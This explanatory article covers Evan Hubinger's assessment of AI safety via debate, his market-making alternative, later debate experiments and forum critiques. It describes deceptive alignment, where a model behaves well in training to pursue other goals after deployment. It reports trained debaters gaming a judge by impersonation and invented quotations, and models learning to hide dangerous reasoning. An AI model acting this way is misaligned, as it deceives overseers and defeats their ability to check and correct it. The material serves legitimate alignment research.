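# Evan Hubinger's assessment of AI safety via debate and his alternative, AI safety via market making

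## Debate and Hubinger's assessment of it

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning copy. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), all then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate*. Evan Hubinger (2020) assessed it alongside ten other proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He left several questions about debate open. Within a month he published his own proposal, AI safety via market making, in which one model predicts what a human will finally conclude and a second model looks for arguments that change the prediction.

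Both methods address a shortage of reliable feedback. A person can teach a robot to pick up a block by demonstrating it. If the robot has an unfamiliar body and must learn a backflip, the person cannot demonstrate the move but can watch the robot's attempts and say which was best. Both kinds of teaching fail on harder tasks, where the person cannot tell a good answer from one with a subtle flaw. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply. The exchange continues until it reaches a point that a person can judge.

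### The debate game

In a debate, two debaters see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, since one debater's win is the other's loss. After training, the user can ask a question and take the opening answer without holding the debate.

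Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who decided at this point would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind.

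The debaters leave out many relevant considerations, such as the beaches of Bali and the summer temperatures of Alaska. The debate follows one line through a huge tree of possible arguments, and that line can be trusted only if both debaters chose the strongest argument they could find at every point. Similarly, a beginner at Go cannot evaluate a champion program's move, but can watch two copies of the program play on from it and count the score at the end.

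Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues left that claim for experiments to test, and their own first experiment was small. Two agents took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, each trying to convince it of a different answer. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Unlike debaters who argue in sentences, however, these agents could not present false evidence, because they could reveal only the image's actual pixels.

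Their theoretical argument replaces the human judge with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. If Alice makes one statement x and H checks it, debate can settle any question in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies the evidence. If Bob may reply with y, Alice wins exactly when

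∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question, debate between perfect players reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question it could never answer alone. Suppose Alice tells H how many primes there are below some enormous number. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and H tests whether that number is prime. The proof assumes Bob has unlimited computing power to find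 which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues offered such results as analogies and did not expect real models to match them.

### The four criteria

Hubinger assessed every proposal on his list with the same four questions. The outer alignment question is whether people would want a model that fully pursued whatever its training rewarded. In *Writeup*, a report on debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a case where the answer is no. Someone hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has an incentive to give lazy, incorrect answers that sound right, as would a model trained on the same reward.

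Inner alignment is about what training actually produces. Training selects a model for its behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. In an example Hubinger gave in a 2020 podcast interview, a model learns to solve small mazes in which a green arrow marks the exit. The model may have learned to reach either the exit or the arrow, and only a maze with the arrow somewhere else would show which.

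Deceptive alignment is the inner alignment failure that concerned Hubinger most. Suppose the model's goal is to reach as many green arrows as possible, now and later, and it has worked out that training will alter this goal if it ever chooses an arrow over the exit. Its best plan is to head for the exit throughout training and pursue arrows once deployed. Behavioural tests would not reveal the problem, because the plan includes doing well in them.

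The plan makes sense only for a model whose objective extends beyond the current task, which is why Hubinger is interested in myopia. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, divides experience into steps and episodes. In debate, a step is one argument and an episode is one whole debate. A per-step myopic debater would choose each argument for its immediate reward and ignore the rest of the debate. A per-episode myopic debater might concede a point early to win later in the same debate, but it would never lose one debate to gain something in the next. Behaving well now to gain freedom after training would serve neither debater's objective.

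Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. A method that needed an expert to grade millions of attempts by hand would probably fail. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work that people want from advanced AI. A system that gave excellent advice but could not react fast enough to run a factory might fall short. Hubinger included both criteria because doing nothing is also safe, in the narrow sense that it causes no catastrophe itself, but it does not reduce the danger from everyone else's AI.

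### The version he assessed

Hubinger analyzed one of the many forms of debate and warned that debate's inventors might not endorse the version he chose. In this version, a model called Alice learns to win debates against a copy of itself, called Bob, before a human judge. He added cross-examination and transparency tools.

Cross-examination came out of the OpenAI experiments, in which people debated short, tricky physics problems, one side honestly and the other dishonestly. Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest side often escaped by being vague. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air, and the dishonest debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made a statement, and show the judge the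 answer. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot fit its answer to the attack.

For example, a debater might claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, by counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The earlier copy has to say whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the debater has counted 5 twice; otherwise, the only prime in that range is 7 and the count of two is wrong.

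In Hubinger's version, Alice can use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, to examine an earlier copy of Bob. She can win the debate by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous reasoning, and Bob can do the same to Alice. The judge's verdict therefore rewards the debaters for checking each other's inner alignment as well as for arguing well.

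### What he found uncertain

The first debater may defend any position, and Hubinger reasoned that with enough training it will choose the one most likely to win. Users who ask the first debater for its position will therefore get whatever kind of answer wins most often, whether or not it is honest and helpful.

Hubinger called it a very open question whether honesty would win, and said the outcome could depend on the questions, the skill of the judges and the length of the debate. For example, he thought an argument with many parts may be harder to defend whether or not it is true, so a complicated true argument could lose to a simple false one. He had already raised a related worry with the OpenAI team, that attack and defence may not be equally easy, which is a known problem in competitive policy debate. Barnes and colleagues responded with rules under which the debaters speak at the same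 time, and each makes a case and attacks the other's. Hubinger thought that careful design of this kind, including cross-examination, could help.

In the podcast interview, Hubinger compared debate with amplification. In imitative amplification, a human answers questions with a model's help while the model learns to imitate that human. Repeated without limit, this process approaches an enormous tree of people consulting one another, so its safety depends on whether people organised that way would do the right thing. Assessing debate requires predicting something more abstract, namely what a person would believe after hearing the best arguments and counterarguments on every side. Some false arguments might be so persuasive that no reply could undo their effect. Hubinger said debate was "at least more questionable" on outer alignment.

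The inner alignment problem in debate arises from Bob's role. Alice has taken the position most likely to win, so Bob must defend the next best one and make arguments that it does not believe. A rule against all deception would therefore prohibit normal debate. Debate needs a narrower condition that permits insincere arguments but excludes deceptive alignment, and Hubinger was unsure what that condition could be. His candidate was per-episode myopia, in which a debater cares only about winning the current debate. Such a debater can mislead the judge without trying to influence what happens after training. But he thought per-episode myopia might be difficult to enforce. Market making would use per-step myopia, which may be easier.

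Debaters also have to learn that inspecting a model can win a debate, how to inspect one, and which bad behaviour to look for. To learn to catch deception, they would seem to need practice on deceptive models, which the method is meant to avoid producing. In the interview, Hubinger added that rewarding debaters for exposing deceptive thinking could also encourage models to hide it.

Debate trains models through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. Self-play had already produced models that mastered Go and performed impressively at Dota 2 and StarCraft. In those games, software determines who won. Debate needs a person to read and decide, which sharply reduces the amount of training data, so the model has to learn far more from each game. Irving and colleagues had suggested training another model to predict the judge's decisions and letting it settle most debates,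 on the assumption that judging is easier than debating. Hubinger considered the same remedy and warned that it could create new safety problems. One plausible problem is that debaters would learn to persuade the predictor, including by exploiting its mistakes.

Debate did best on performance, at least in theory. Hubinger saw a strong argument for debate in the proof that, with cross-examination, it reaches NEXP, a class larger than PSPACE. But he added that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the practical advantage over methods that reach only NP might be very small. In the interview, he wondered whether a system that only answers questions could compete in the market for advanced AI.

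These criticisms do not amount to a rejection of debate. In the same interview, Hubinger said that every proposal on his list had strong arguments for it, and he cited debate and amplification together as evidence of progress on outer alignment. He was probably most optimistic about, and worked most on, imitative amplification with an added safeguard, in which an overseer inspects the model during training and penalises signs of dangerous reasoning.

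### The same doubts since 2020

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described another way a dishonest debater can win, the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater builds a long argument with an error somewhere in it. Both sides know the conclusion is false but neither can find the error, and to the judge this looks much like a sound argument under unfair attack. In their toy example, the dishonest side argues that a huge composite number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Hubinger's assessment and his alternative both appeared earlier that year. This problem did not motivate them, although the OpenAI report he cited contains an early form of it.

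In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, including Irving, worked out what else debate would need. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research with false results. The argument requires that training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play, that debaters who play that well give correct answers nearly all the time, that the error rate stays low once the agent is at work, and that the remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.

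The claim that good play yields correct answers raises Hubinger's outer alignment question again, and it still depends on judges without serious systematic biases and on rules that defeat obfuscated arguments. The sketch handles inner alignment differently from his version of debate, in which the debaters inspect each other. In the sketch, the company keeps training the agent while it works and confines it to settings where a few bad actions do little damage. This protection fails where a few mistakes could be catastrophic. It also requires evidence that the model is not avoiding successful strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced, and Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to get such evidence robustly. They judged that nobody could yet make a strong alignment argument from the sketch.

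By 2026, researchers could test debate by training capable language models with it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. One debater, Alice, wrote a solution and another, Bob, criticised it. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, judged the debate by voting eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

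When Alice trained without Bob, it learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or Bob, and its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The gain from adding Bob was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because on questions with no answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

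This result is encouraging about whether honesty wins, but it depended heavily on how the debate was set up. In early runs without a word limit, Bob exploited the judge's preference for long answers and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left Bob little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless the rules restrain them. When they weakened the judge, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and giving Alice a rebuttal recovered most of the lost accuracy. These findings match Hubinger's expectation that the outcome would depend on details such as the quality of the judge and the length of the debate.

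Bob also remained insincere when instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, since it received more reward when Alice lost. So freeing the second debater from having to defend a rival answer does not make it sincere if the reward still favours attack. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let their critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer and allowed both sides to win. The critic helped a weaker judge in the three of five model pairings in which it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked what it said. They did not train the debaters, so their result cannot show whether a critic would stay sincere when trained for reward.

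Inner alignment remains largely untested. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction, but they call this a relatively mild test. Training can override an instruction in a prompt much more easily than a goal that a model conceals. The researchers left for later any test of learned misbehaviour of the kind Hubinger and others deliberately trained into models in 2024. Their debaters also had no transparency tools, so the experiment did not test whether rewarding one model can get it to expose another's hidden reasoning.

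With an AI judge, debate no longer required the human time that had worried Hubinger, but it still needed more training steps than the method without a critic. Later work also supports his caution about the complexity results. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) accepts that a judge could in principle certify answers to any problem in PSPACE. But it argues that research on supervising advanced AI should centre on learning, because a proof that a judge could recognise the right answer does not show that training will produce a model able to find it.

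## How AI safety via market making works

Hubinger's post *AI safety via market making* describes a setup with two models and a human, H, who will eventually answer a question. One model, M, predicts H's answer. The other, Adv, writes arguments to change M's prediction. Unlike debate, market making has no opposing sides or winner. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong, dates the post to 26 June 2020, four weeks after Hubinger's paper on the eleven proposals.

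### The procedure for yes-or-no questions

In the simplest version, H can answer only yes or no. At each step t, M outputs a probability p_t that H will end up saying yes. Training on one question runs as follows.

1. M reads the question and any arguments made so far, and outputs p_t.
2. Adv reads the same text, consults M and writes one argument.
3. The argument joins the transcript.
4. M reads the longer transcript and makes a new prediction. The loop repeats until the predictions stop changing or a set number of rounds has passed.
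5. H reads the question and every argument, then gives a final probability of yes, called p*.

Hubinger later edited the second step so that Adv could also ask M about other questions. One of his arguments about the method's power depends on this change.

After training, the developers discard Adv and deploy M. A user asks M a question and takes its first prediction, without showing it any arguments. Hubinger expected Adv to be of little use by then, because its target keeps changing as M learns to account for the arguments Adv has found.

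Each model has a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. M's loss at step t is

L_M,t = −p* log p_t − (1−p*) log(1−p_t).

If H ends up certain that the answer is yes, p* is 1 and the loss is −log p_t, which is zero if M predicted 1 and grows without limit as M's prediction approaches 0. If H ends up certain of no, the loss is −log(1 − p_t), so it is zero at a prediction of 0 and unbounded near 1. Otherwise, the formula weights these two terms by the probabilities H assigns to yes and no. The slope of the loss is (p_t − p*) / (p_t(1 − p_t)), which is negative when the prediction is below p* and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest when p_t equals p*.

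Adv's loss is simpler:

L_Adv,t = −|p_(t+1) − p_t|.

The minus sign means a bigger change in M's prediction gives a lower loss. The direction of the change does not matter, and the formula has no term for whether the argument is true.

In this invented example run, the question is whether a painting is by the nineteenth-century artist whose signature it carries. The losses use natural logarithms.

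| M's prediction | Adv's next argument | M's loss | Adv's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | The paint contains titanium white, which went on sale after the artist's death | 0.73 | −0.40 |
| 0.20 | A restorer repainted part of the canvas in the 1950s | 0.85 | −0.25 |
| 0.45 | The frame dates from the right decade | 0.69 | 0 |

H reads all three arguments and gives p* = 0.45. M makes no further prediction after the argument about the frame, so Adv's loss uses p* in place of that prediction. Adv gets no reward for the argument because it did not change the probability.

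M's last prediction matched H's final view exactly, but its loss was still 0.69, the lowest possible, because H remained unsure. If M had output 0.45 throughout, its three losses would have totaled 2.06 instead of 2.27, and Adv would have earned nothing at any step. The formula compares every prediction, including the first, with H's final view, so M does best by allowing for the pigment and the restorer before Adv mentions either. This is the equilibrium Hubinger wanted, in which M's prediction already reflects every argument that could change it.

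Adv argued against the painting's authenticity and then for it. A debater has to defend one answer, but Adv is rewarded for reversing its argument whenever that argument has pushed the prediction too far. This incentive resembles Katja Grace's earlier scheme of paying a liar each time their information changes your mind. It depends on myopia, because an Adv that optimized for later steps could get more reward by releasing its evidence a little at a time.

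### The market analogy

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares in a claim X. A "yes" share pays $1 if X turns out true, and a "no" share pays $1 if it turns out false. If a yes share costs p dollars, a no share costs 1−p, and traders usually read p as the market's estimate of how likely X is.

Hubinger imagined a trader who can also influence X. The trader can take some action, a, that changes the probability of X to p_a, and can buy shares at the old price first. The trader's budget, B, is too small to move the price by itself. Spending it all on yes shares buys B/p of them, with an expected payout of B·p_a/p. Spending it on no shares gives B·(1−p_a)/(1−p). The trader picks whichever is better, so the expected return is

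B·max(p_a/p, (1−p_a)/(1−p)).

The return is lowest when the action leaves the probability unchanged, and it rises as p_a moves away from p in either direction. The trader therefore looks for the action that moves the probability furthest, though the same distance can bring a higher return in one direction than in the other.

Suppose the price is $0.90 and the trader has $9. If the trader can raise the probability to 1.0, $9 buys ten yes shares, which pay $10, for a profit of $1. If the trader can lower it to 0.8, $9 buys ninety no shares at $0.10 each, with an expected payout of $18 and an expected profit of $9. Both actions move the probability by 0.1, so Adv's loss is −0.1 in both cases. The trader's profit and Adv's loss agree completely only when the price is $0.50. At any other price, a trader and Adv might choose different arguments.

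They do agree about when there is nothing left to gain. If the price stays put while such a trader is looking for ways to move it, it must already reflect whatever the trader could do. Hubinger therefore interprets a stable price as roughly the probability of X after all possible manipulation, even if none of it has happened yet. A trader who can influence the outcome would be a problem in an ordinary market, but here the price is useful because it reflects that influence in advance.

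This becomes a training method when X is H's final answer of yes, the trader's actions are arguments, M is the market maker who quotes the price, and Adv is the trader. Once the prediction is stable, it estimates what H would believe after hearing every argument that could change that belief. Hubinger called this a sort of reflective equilibrium.

Unlike a market, a training run can't continue indefinitely, so Hubinger proposed running the loop until the prediction settles. By then no single further argument should move it much, or Adv would have used that argument already. This reasoning doesn't cover a case that persuades only when Adv spreads it over two steps, because Adv gets no reward for the first step and, being myopic, has no reason to take it.

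### Questions with open answers

A system that outputs only yes or no gives no explanation, which is a serious limitation when some of its answers are bound to be wrong. For open questions, M instead assigns a probability to every text that H might write as a final answer. Language models can already represent these probabilities, because they assign a probability to each fragment of text given the text before it. Multiplying those together gives the probability of the whole answer.

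The loop is the same, except that H finishes by writing an answer, A. M's loss is −log P_t(A), where P_t(A) is the probability that M gave to that answer at step t. The loss is low if M gave a high probability to what H wrote.

Adv's reward now has to measure the change in a whole set of probabilities. Hubinger used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how poorly the old prediction forecasts the new one:

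L_Adv,t = −KL(P_(t+1) ‖ P_t), where KL(P_(t+1) ‖ P_t) = Σ P_(t+1)(a) log [P_(t+1)(a) / P_t(a)].

The letter a now stands for a possible answer. The formula divides each answer's new probability by its old one, takes the logarithm, and averages the results, weighting each answer by its new probability. The average is zero if the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose the question is who painted a picture, and M assigns a probability of 0.5 to the artist named on it, 0.3 to a pupil and 0.2 to a forger. Adv outputs an argument about the brushwork, and M's probabilities change to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The named artist contributes −0.16 to the sum, the pupil 0.59 and the forger nothing, so the divergence is 0.43 and Adv's loss is −0.43. If H's final answer is that a pupil painted it, M's loss was 1.20 before the argument and 0.36 after it.

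KL divergence also changes which arguments earn Adv the most reward. On a yes-or-no question, the simpler loss would reward Adv equally for moving M's prediction from 0.40 to 0.60 or from 0.01 to 0.21. Under KL divergence, the first move earns 0.08 and the second 0.46, because M's initial probability of yes was so low in the second case. From a prediction of 0.90, a move to 0.80 earns 0.04 and a move to 1.0 earns 0.11, which is the opposite of the market trader's preference. All three measures reward Adv only for moving the prediction.

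M predicts the text of H's answer, so its prediction changes whenever the expected wording does. If Adv persuaded H to answer in French, M would shift nearly all its probability to different text, and Adv would earn a large reward without affecting what H thinks about the painting.

Market making also differs from debate on open questions. A debate about the painting would set two candidates against each other, perhaps the named artist and the pupil. In market making, Adv can bring up the pupil, then a forger, then someone nobody had considered, and M has to account for all of them. Hubinger gave this as his reason for thinking that market making is at least as outer aligned as debate.

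### How the method could expose a lie

Adv's loss doesn't depend on whether its arguments are true, so Adv might do best by making things up. To discourage this, Hubinger carried over cross-examination and transparency tools from his version of debate. Each argument comes with a stored copy of the version of Adv that wrote it, and Adv can question or inspect that copy at later steps.

In the earlier yes-or-no question about the painting, M's prediction is 0.60. Adv has a laboratory report that found titanium white in one repaired corner, but writes that the laboratory found the pigment all over the canvas. M does not predict that anyone will expose the claim, so its prediction falls to 0.20 and Adv receives a reward of 0.40.

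At the next step, Adv again looks for the argument that will change the prediction most, and exposing its own lie is a good candidate. Adv asks the stored copy which samples contained the pigment. The copy either names only the corner, which contradicts the claim, or invents samples that are not in the report. Adv puts the contradiction in its next argument. H should then disregard the false claim, so M's prediction returns to about 0.60 and Adv receives another 0.40 in reward.

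At this point Adv has been rewarded as much for the lie as for exposing it. The effect on M should eventually discourage lying. If H's final probability is 0.60, M's loss for having predicted 0.20 is 1.05, compared with 0.67 if it had stayed at 0.60. Over many runs, M should learn that such claims get exposed and stop responding to them. Adv then gets no reward for lying, because the lie no longer moves M's prediction.

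Hubinger concluded that this should deter any lie that would be caught, "which hopefully should be all ways of lying." That is a lot to hope for, because a lie that survives both questioning and inspection would still sway H, so M would correctly keep responding to it and Adv would keep its reward.

Arguments can also mislead without containing a lie. In the first run, the paint did contain titanium white, and questioning the copy about that would have turned up nothing false. The prediction recovered because Adv had another relevant fact, the restoration, and was rewarded for mentioning it. These safeguards also don't check M, the model that people will use. Hubinger proposed a separate overseer for that.

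### Training cost and usefulness

Hubinger thought it quite likely that developers could train both models competitively by fine-tuning language models. Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and training it further on a particular task. He did not know how effective this would be. Ideally, M would become better than the original model at predicting what a person will think after hearing the relevant arguments, and therefore more helpful. He said experiments on this would be highly valuable.

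Based on the losses, market making seems to need less human input than debate, where Hubinger had worried about needing a person to decide every game. H reads one transcript for each question, and H's answer is used to score every prediction M made along the way. Adv's reward needs almost no human input because it comes from the difference between two of M's predictions. M plays much the same role as the judge-predicting model that Irving and colleagues had suggested for debate, and the risk is similar: Adv is rewarded for an argument that changes M's prediction even if it would not change H's answer, at least until H's answers have corrected M. Market making also requires training two different models safely, while debate requires only one.

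Developers could train Adv in two ways. With reinforcement learning, they would reward Adv for the change in M's prediction, and H's final answer could serve as the last prediction in the series. Alternatively, they could calculate how a small adjustment to Adv would affect M's next prediction, and adjust Adv accordingly. That calculation can pass through M but not through a person, so M would have to make one more prediction after the final argument.

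The few implementations so far have not tested the claim about fine-tuning. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, showed that openly available language models could play the roles, but had not yet implemented the training steps. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran the loop by prompting existing models, without fine-tuning or a human H. They stopped it after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of one another.

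Like a model trained by debate, M would only answer questions. Hubinger argued that this would be enough if people mainly want advanced AI for cognitive work with language and decisions, such as helping chief executives or AI researchers, and not for tasks like fine motor control. But some cognitive work also involves acting. For example, a researcher may want a system to run an experiment, not just advise on it.

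He expected market making to be at least as useful as debate, because M has to account for every argument that would come up in a two-player debate, as well as others that would not. Its usefulness depends on how much people would gain from knowing what they would conclude after hearing all the arguments. If those arguments left H undecided about the painting, even a perfect M would still output 0.45.

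## Whether the human's final answer would be correct

Suppose training works, and M accurately reports what H would conclude after hearing every argument. The outer alignment question is whether people should want that answer. Hubinger saw a reasonably strong argument that market making does at least as well as debate on this question, because Adv is not limited to two positions. In a debate, the true account of a painting's origin might never come up if it sounds only third most plausible at first.

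Hearing more positions doesn't help if H ends up preferring a false one. Hubinger acknowledged in *AI safety via market making* that the method shares this problem with debate, and he hoped cross-examination would help. In the comments under the post, he said market making would probably end up somewhere better than debate, "but I don't believe that very strongly."

### Settled answers and correct answers

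M's prediction is supposed to settle once no further argument would change H's mind. The commenter Ofer described how it could settle too early. Adv's first argument might manipulate H into a firm view and persuade H to read nothing else. Adv would then get the largest reward available for that step. Later arguments could not affect H's final answer, so M's prediction would stop changing, just as it would if H had weighed every objection.

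Cross-examination would not fix this, because Adv reports what it finds in later arguments, which H never reads. A rule that H must read the whole transcript would prevent the simplest version of this problem, but an argument could still lead H to dismiss everything that follows. Ofer noted that debate seems to have the same problem.

Another commenter asked about questions that take a very long time to settle. An example is asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. After hundreds of years of argument, people still don't fully understand whether voting is rational, or what stops harmful ideas from spreading under free speech. If training always ended after a fixed number of arguments, M would learn to predict H's view at that point, which on a question like this might depend mostly on H's background beliefs and psychology. The error would matter less if H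 stayed unsure until the arguments ran out, but most people find that hard.

Hubinger replied that he had in mind training that runs until the prediction settles. He could not say what M would do with a question that takes H longer than any in training, because that depends on unknown facts about how neural networks generalise. The commenter then raised urgent cases, such as whether to join an AI-based system of government, or how to respond to a hostile superintelligence that demands most of humanity's resources. Hubinger preferred to avoid irreversible decisions while people are still working things out, though he accepted that this might not be possible. He also hoped more capable systems would give better advice, if people could get them to report honestly what they know.

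The 1690 example also shows a limit of arguments. Much of what people now know about democracy comes from countries that tried it. Adv could have predicted the results, but H would have had little way to check the predictions.

### Adding a list of numbers

Rohin Shah, who wrote for the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, liked the simplicity of looking for the point where people stop changing their minds. But he thought that, with transcripts of the same length, market making could answer only much easier questions than debate could. A debate judge has to decide which of two arguments is better, while H in market making has to work out the right answer from the arguments.

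His example was a sum of N numbers, where H can add only two numbers at a time. A debater might claim that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 18, when the sum is 17. The players halve the list, as they halved the range when counting primes. The debater gives subtotals of 8 and 10, the opponent disputes the 10, and H adds 2 and 7 and gets 9. A debate about 1,024 numbers takes about ten rounds.

In market making, H has no reason to trust a subtotal that Adv only asserts, so Adv has to show every addition: 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 + 2 = 10, then 10 + 7 = 17. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 such steps. Shah concluded that market making would be less useful than debate if the transcripts were equally long, and would take more resources to train if its transcripts were long enough to make up the difference. In complexity terms, he put market making at NP and debate at PSPACE.

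Hubinger answered that Adv can cite M's own answers to smaller questions. This was why he edited the procedure to let Adv ask M about anything. In his proof, H ignores all but two kinds of argument. Adv may say that the sum of a single number is that number. For a longer list, Adv may cite the answers M considers most likely for the two halves, and H adds them. The proof then works upwards by induction:

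1. **Single numbers.** If M gives anything but 3 for the sum of the list containing only 3, Adv can state the correct answer, H will accept it, and M's prediction will have to move. M can avoid this only by answering 3 from the start. The same goes for 5, 2 and 7.
2. **Pairs.** M now answers correctly for 3 and for 5, so Adv can cite both answers and H can add them. M's only safe answer for the pair is 8. For 2 and 7 it is 9.
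3. **The whole list.** Adv can cite 8 and 9, and H can check that they make 17. If M predicted 18, Adv could earn a reward by correcting it, so M has to predict 17 before Adv has made any argument.

At the intended equilibrium, H does one addition, however long the list is, because M's answers to the smaller questions supply the other sums.

### Circular citations

Shah objected that H now relies on answers from M that H cannot check. During training, many of those answers will be wrong. Adv can cite a wrong answer, H will accept it, and training will reward M for a mistake.

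Errors in the sum don't last because every claim depends on claims about shorter lists, down to single numbers that H can read. The claims behind other questions may have no such order. Shah imagined M answering that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. Adv can justify each false answer by citing the other, and the algebra that connects them is valid. Anyone can spot the errors in numbers this small, but in much longer equations H might be able to check only the algebra, and M's answers would then be stable and consistent with each other but wrong.

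Hubinger believed that H could, in theory, insist on a non-circular order for any claim that a computer can settle. Shah replied that H would not manage this in practice, and compared the idea to saying that H could in theory write a reward that captures everything H wants. But he thought the problem might be unimportant, because most claims can be supported in a huge number of ways and it would be surprising if M's errors were consistent across all of them. Hubinger and Shah both wanted to see experiments.

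Another participant suggested that H would naturally find the orderly argument more convincing. If M says that all but the last number add up to 143, and the last number is 12, then adding them to get 155 is more direct than going through a longer list and subtracting. H would also know that a half-trained M is more reliable on short lists, so correct answers could spread from short lists to long ones. The participant admitted that this seems less natural outside calculation, where often nobody can say which case is simpler. Shah agreed and said this was his main point. For example, whether democracy is a good idea depends partly on how well voters judge policies, but that is not obviously the easier question.

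They also disagreed about misleading shortcuts. Shah imagined Adv outputting a claim that it had picked two of 100 numbers at random, 20 and 30, and estimated the total at 2,500. In fact, those were among the largest numbers, and the total is about 1,000. If H gives this argument any weight at all, Adv has an incentive to output it. Hubinger answered that Adv gains nothing in the long run if another argument, such as a reminder to trust only the step-by-step method, can undo the effect. Shah objected that the corrections have to fit in the transcript. Hubinger replied that Adv could save space by citing M again, this time on whether H should believe the argument about the sample.

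Debate may handle short circular arguments better. A debate follows one line of argument, so if a claim rests on itself, the opponent can point to the repetition. This fails when the circle is longer than the transcript. Shah hoped that such debates would end in a draw, or that the dishonest side would lose to an opponent who said early on that the allotted time was too short to decide the matter, but he said he was pretty unsure about this. One commenter proposed deducting part of a debater's score each time they ask to examine a claim more deeply. An honest debater could accept these deductions because an honest argument, unlike a circular one, eventually reaches something the judge can check.

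Amplification is also vulnerable to short circles. Hubinger agreed that, without a rule forcing people to break questions into smaller ones, amplification could have several self-consistent sets of answers. The process that selected one would then strongly influence the result.

Shah did accept Hubinger's main theoretical claim that market making could, in the limit, solve any problem a computer can, provided that H can cite and trust M and training does not fail.

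### Complexity classes

Hubinger worked out this claim in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post from 16 July 2020. A complexity class is a set of problems grouped by how the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows with the length of the question. He assumed that H can solve every problem in the class P and nothing harder, that the models have unlimited computing power, and that H can consult them during training.

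Under those assumptions, a proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. It is enough that H could trust the answers if H knew the model was optimal, even if H could not check them.

Six days later, Hubinger published a corrected list. In this table, n is the length of the question, and each class contains all the classes above it.

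| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals shown to access it |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in time limited by a fixed power of n, as when sorting a list | Training a model to imitate H |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with memory limited by a fixed power of n, however long it takes | Debate |
| EXP | A computer can solve them in time limited by 2 raised to a fixed power of n | Market making; amplification |
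| NEXP | A computer can check a "yes" answer in that much time if someone supplies the evidence, which may itself be exponentially long | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Some program always finishes with the right answer, with no limit on time or memory | Market making with pointers; amplification with pointers |

Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so the table should not be read as a ranking. Each result shows that a proposal reaches at least a certain complexity class, and a better strategy for H might take it further. In the original list, market making was the only proposal at EXP, and amplification was at PSPACE. Amplification moved up within a week, with no change to the method, because Hubinger found that his market-making proof also worked for it.

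With optimal players and a judge in P, ordinary debate can solve every problem in PSPACE and no others. Comparing this result with those for market making is misleading, because in Hubinger's market-making proofs H can rely on M's answers to other questions, while the judge in ordinary debate has no such help. Cross-examination gives the judge similar help, and debate with it reaches a higher complexity class than market making without pointers.

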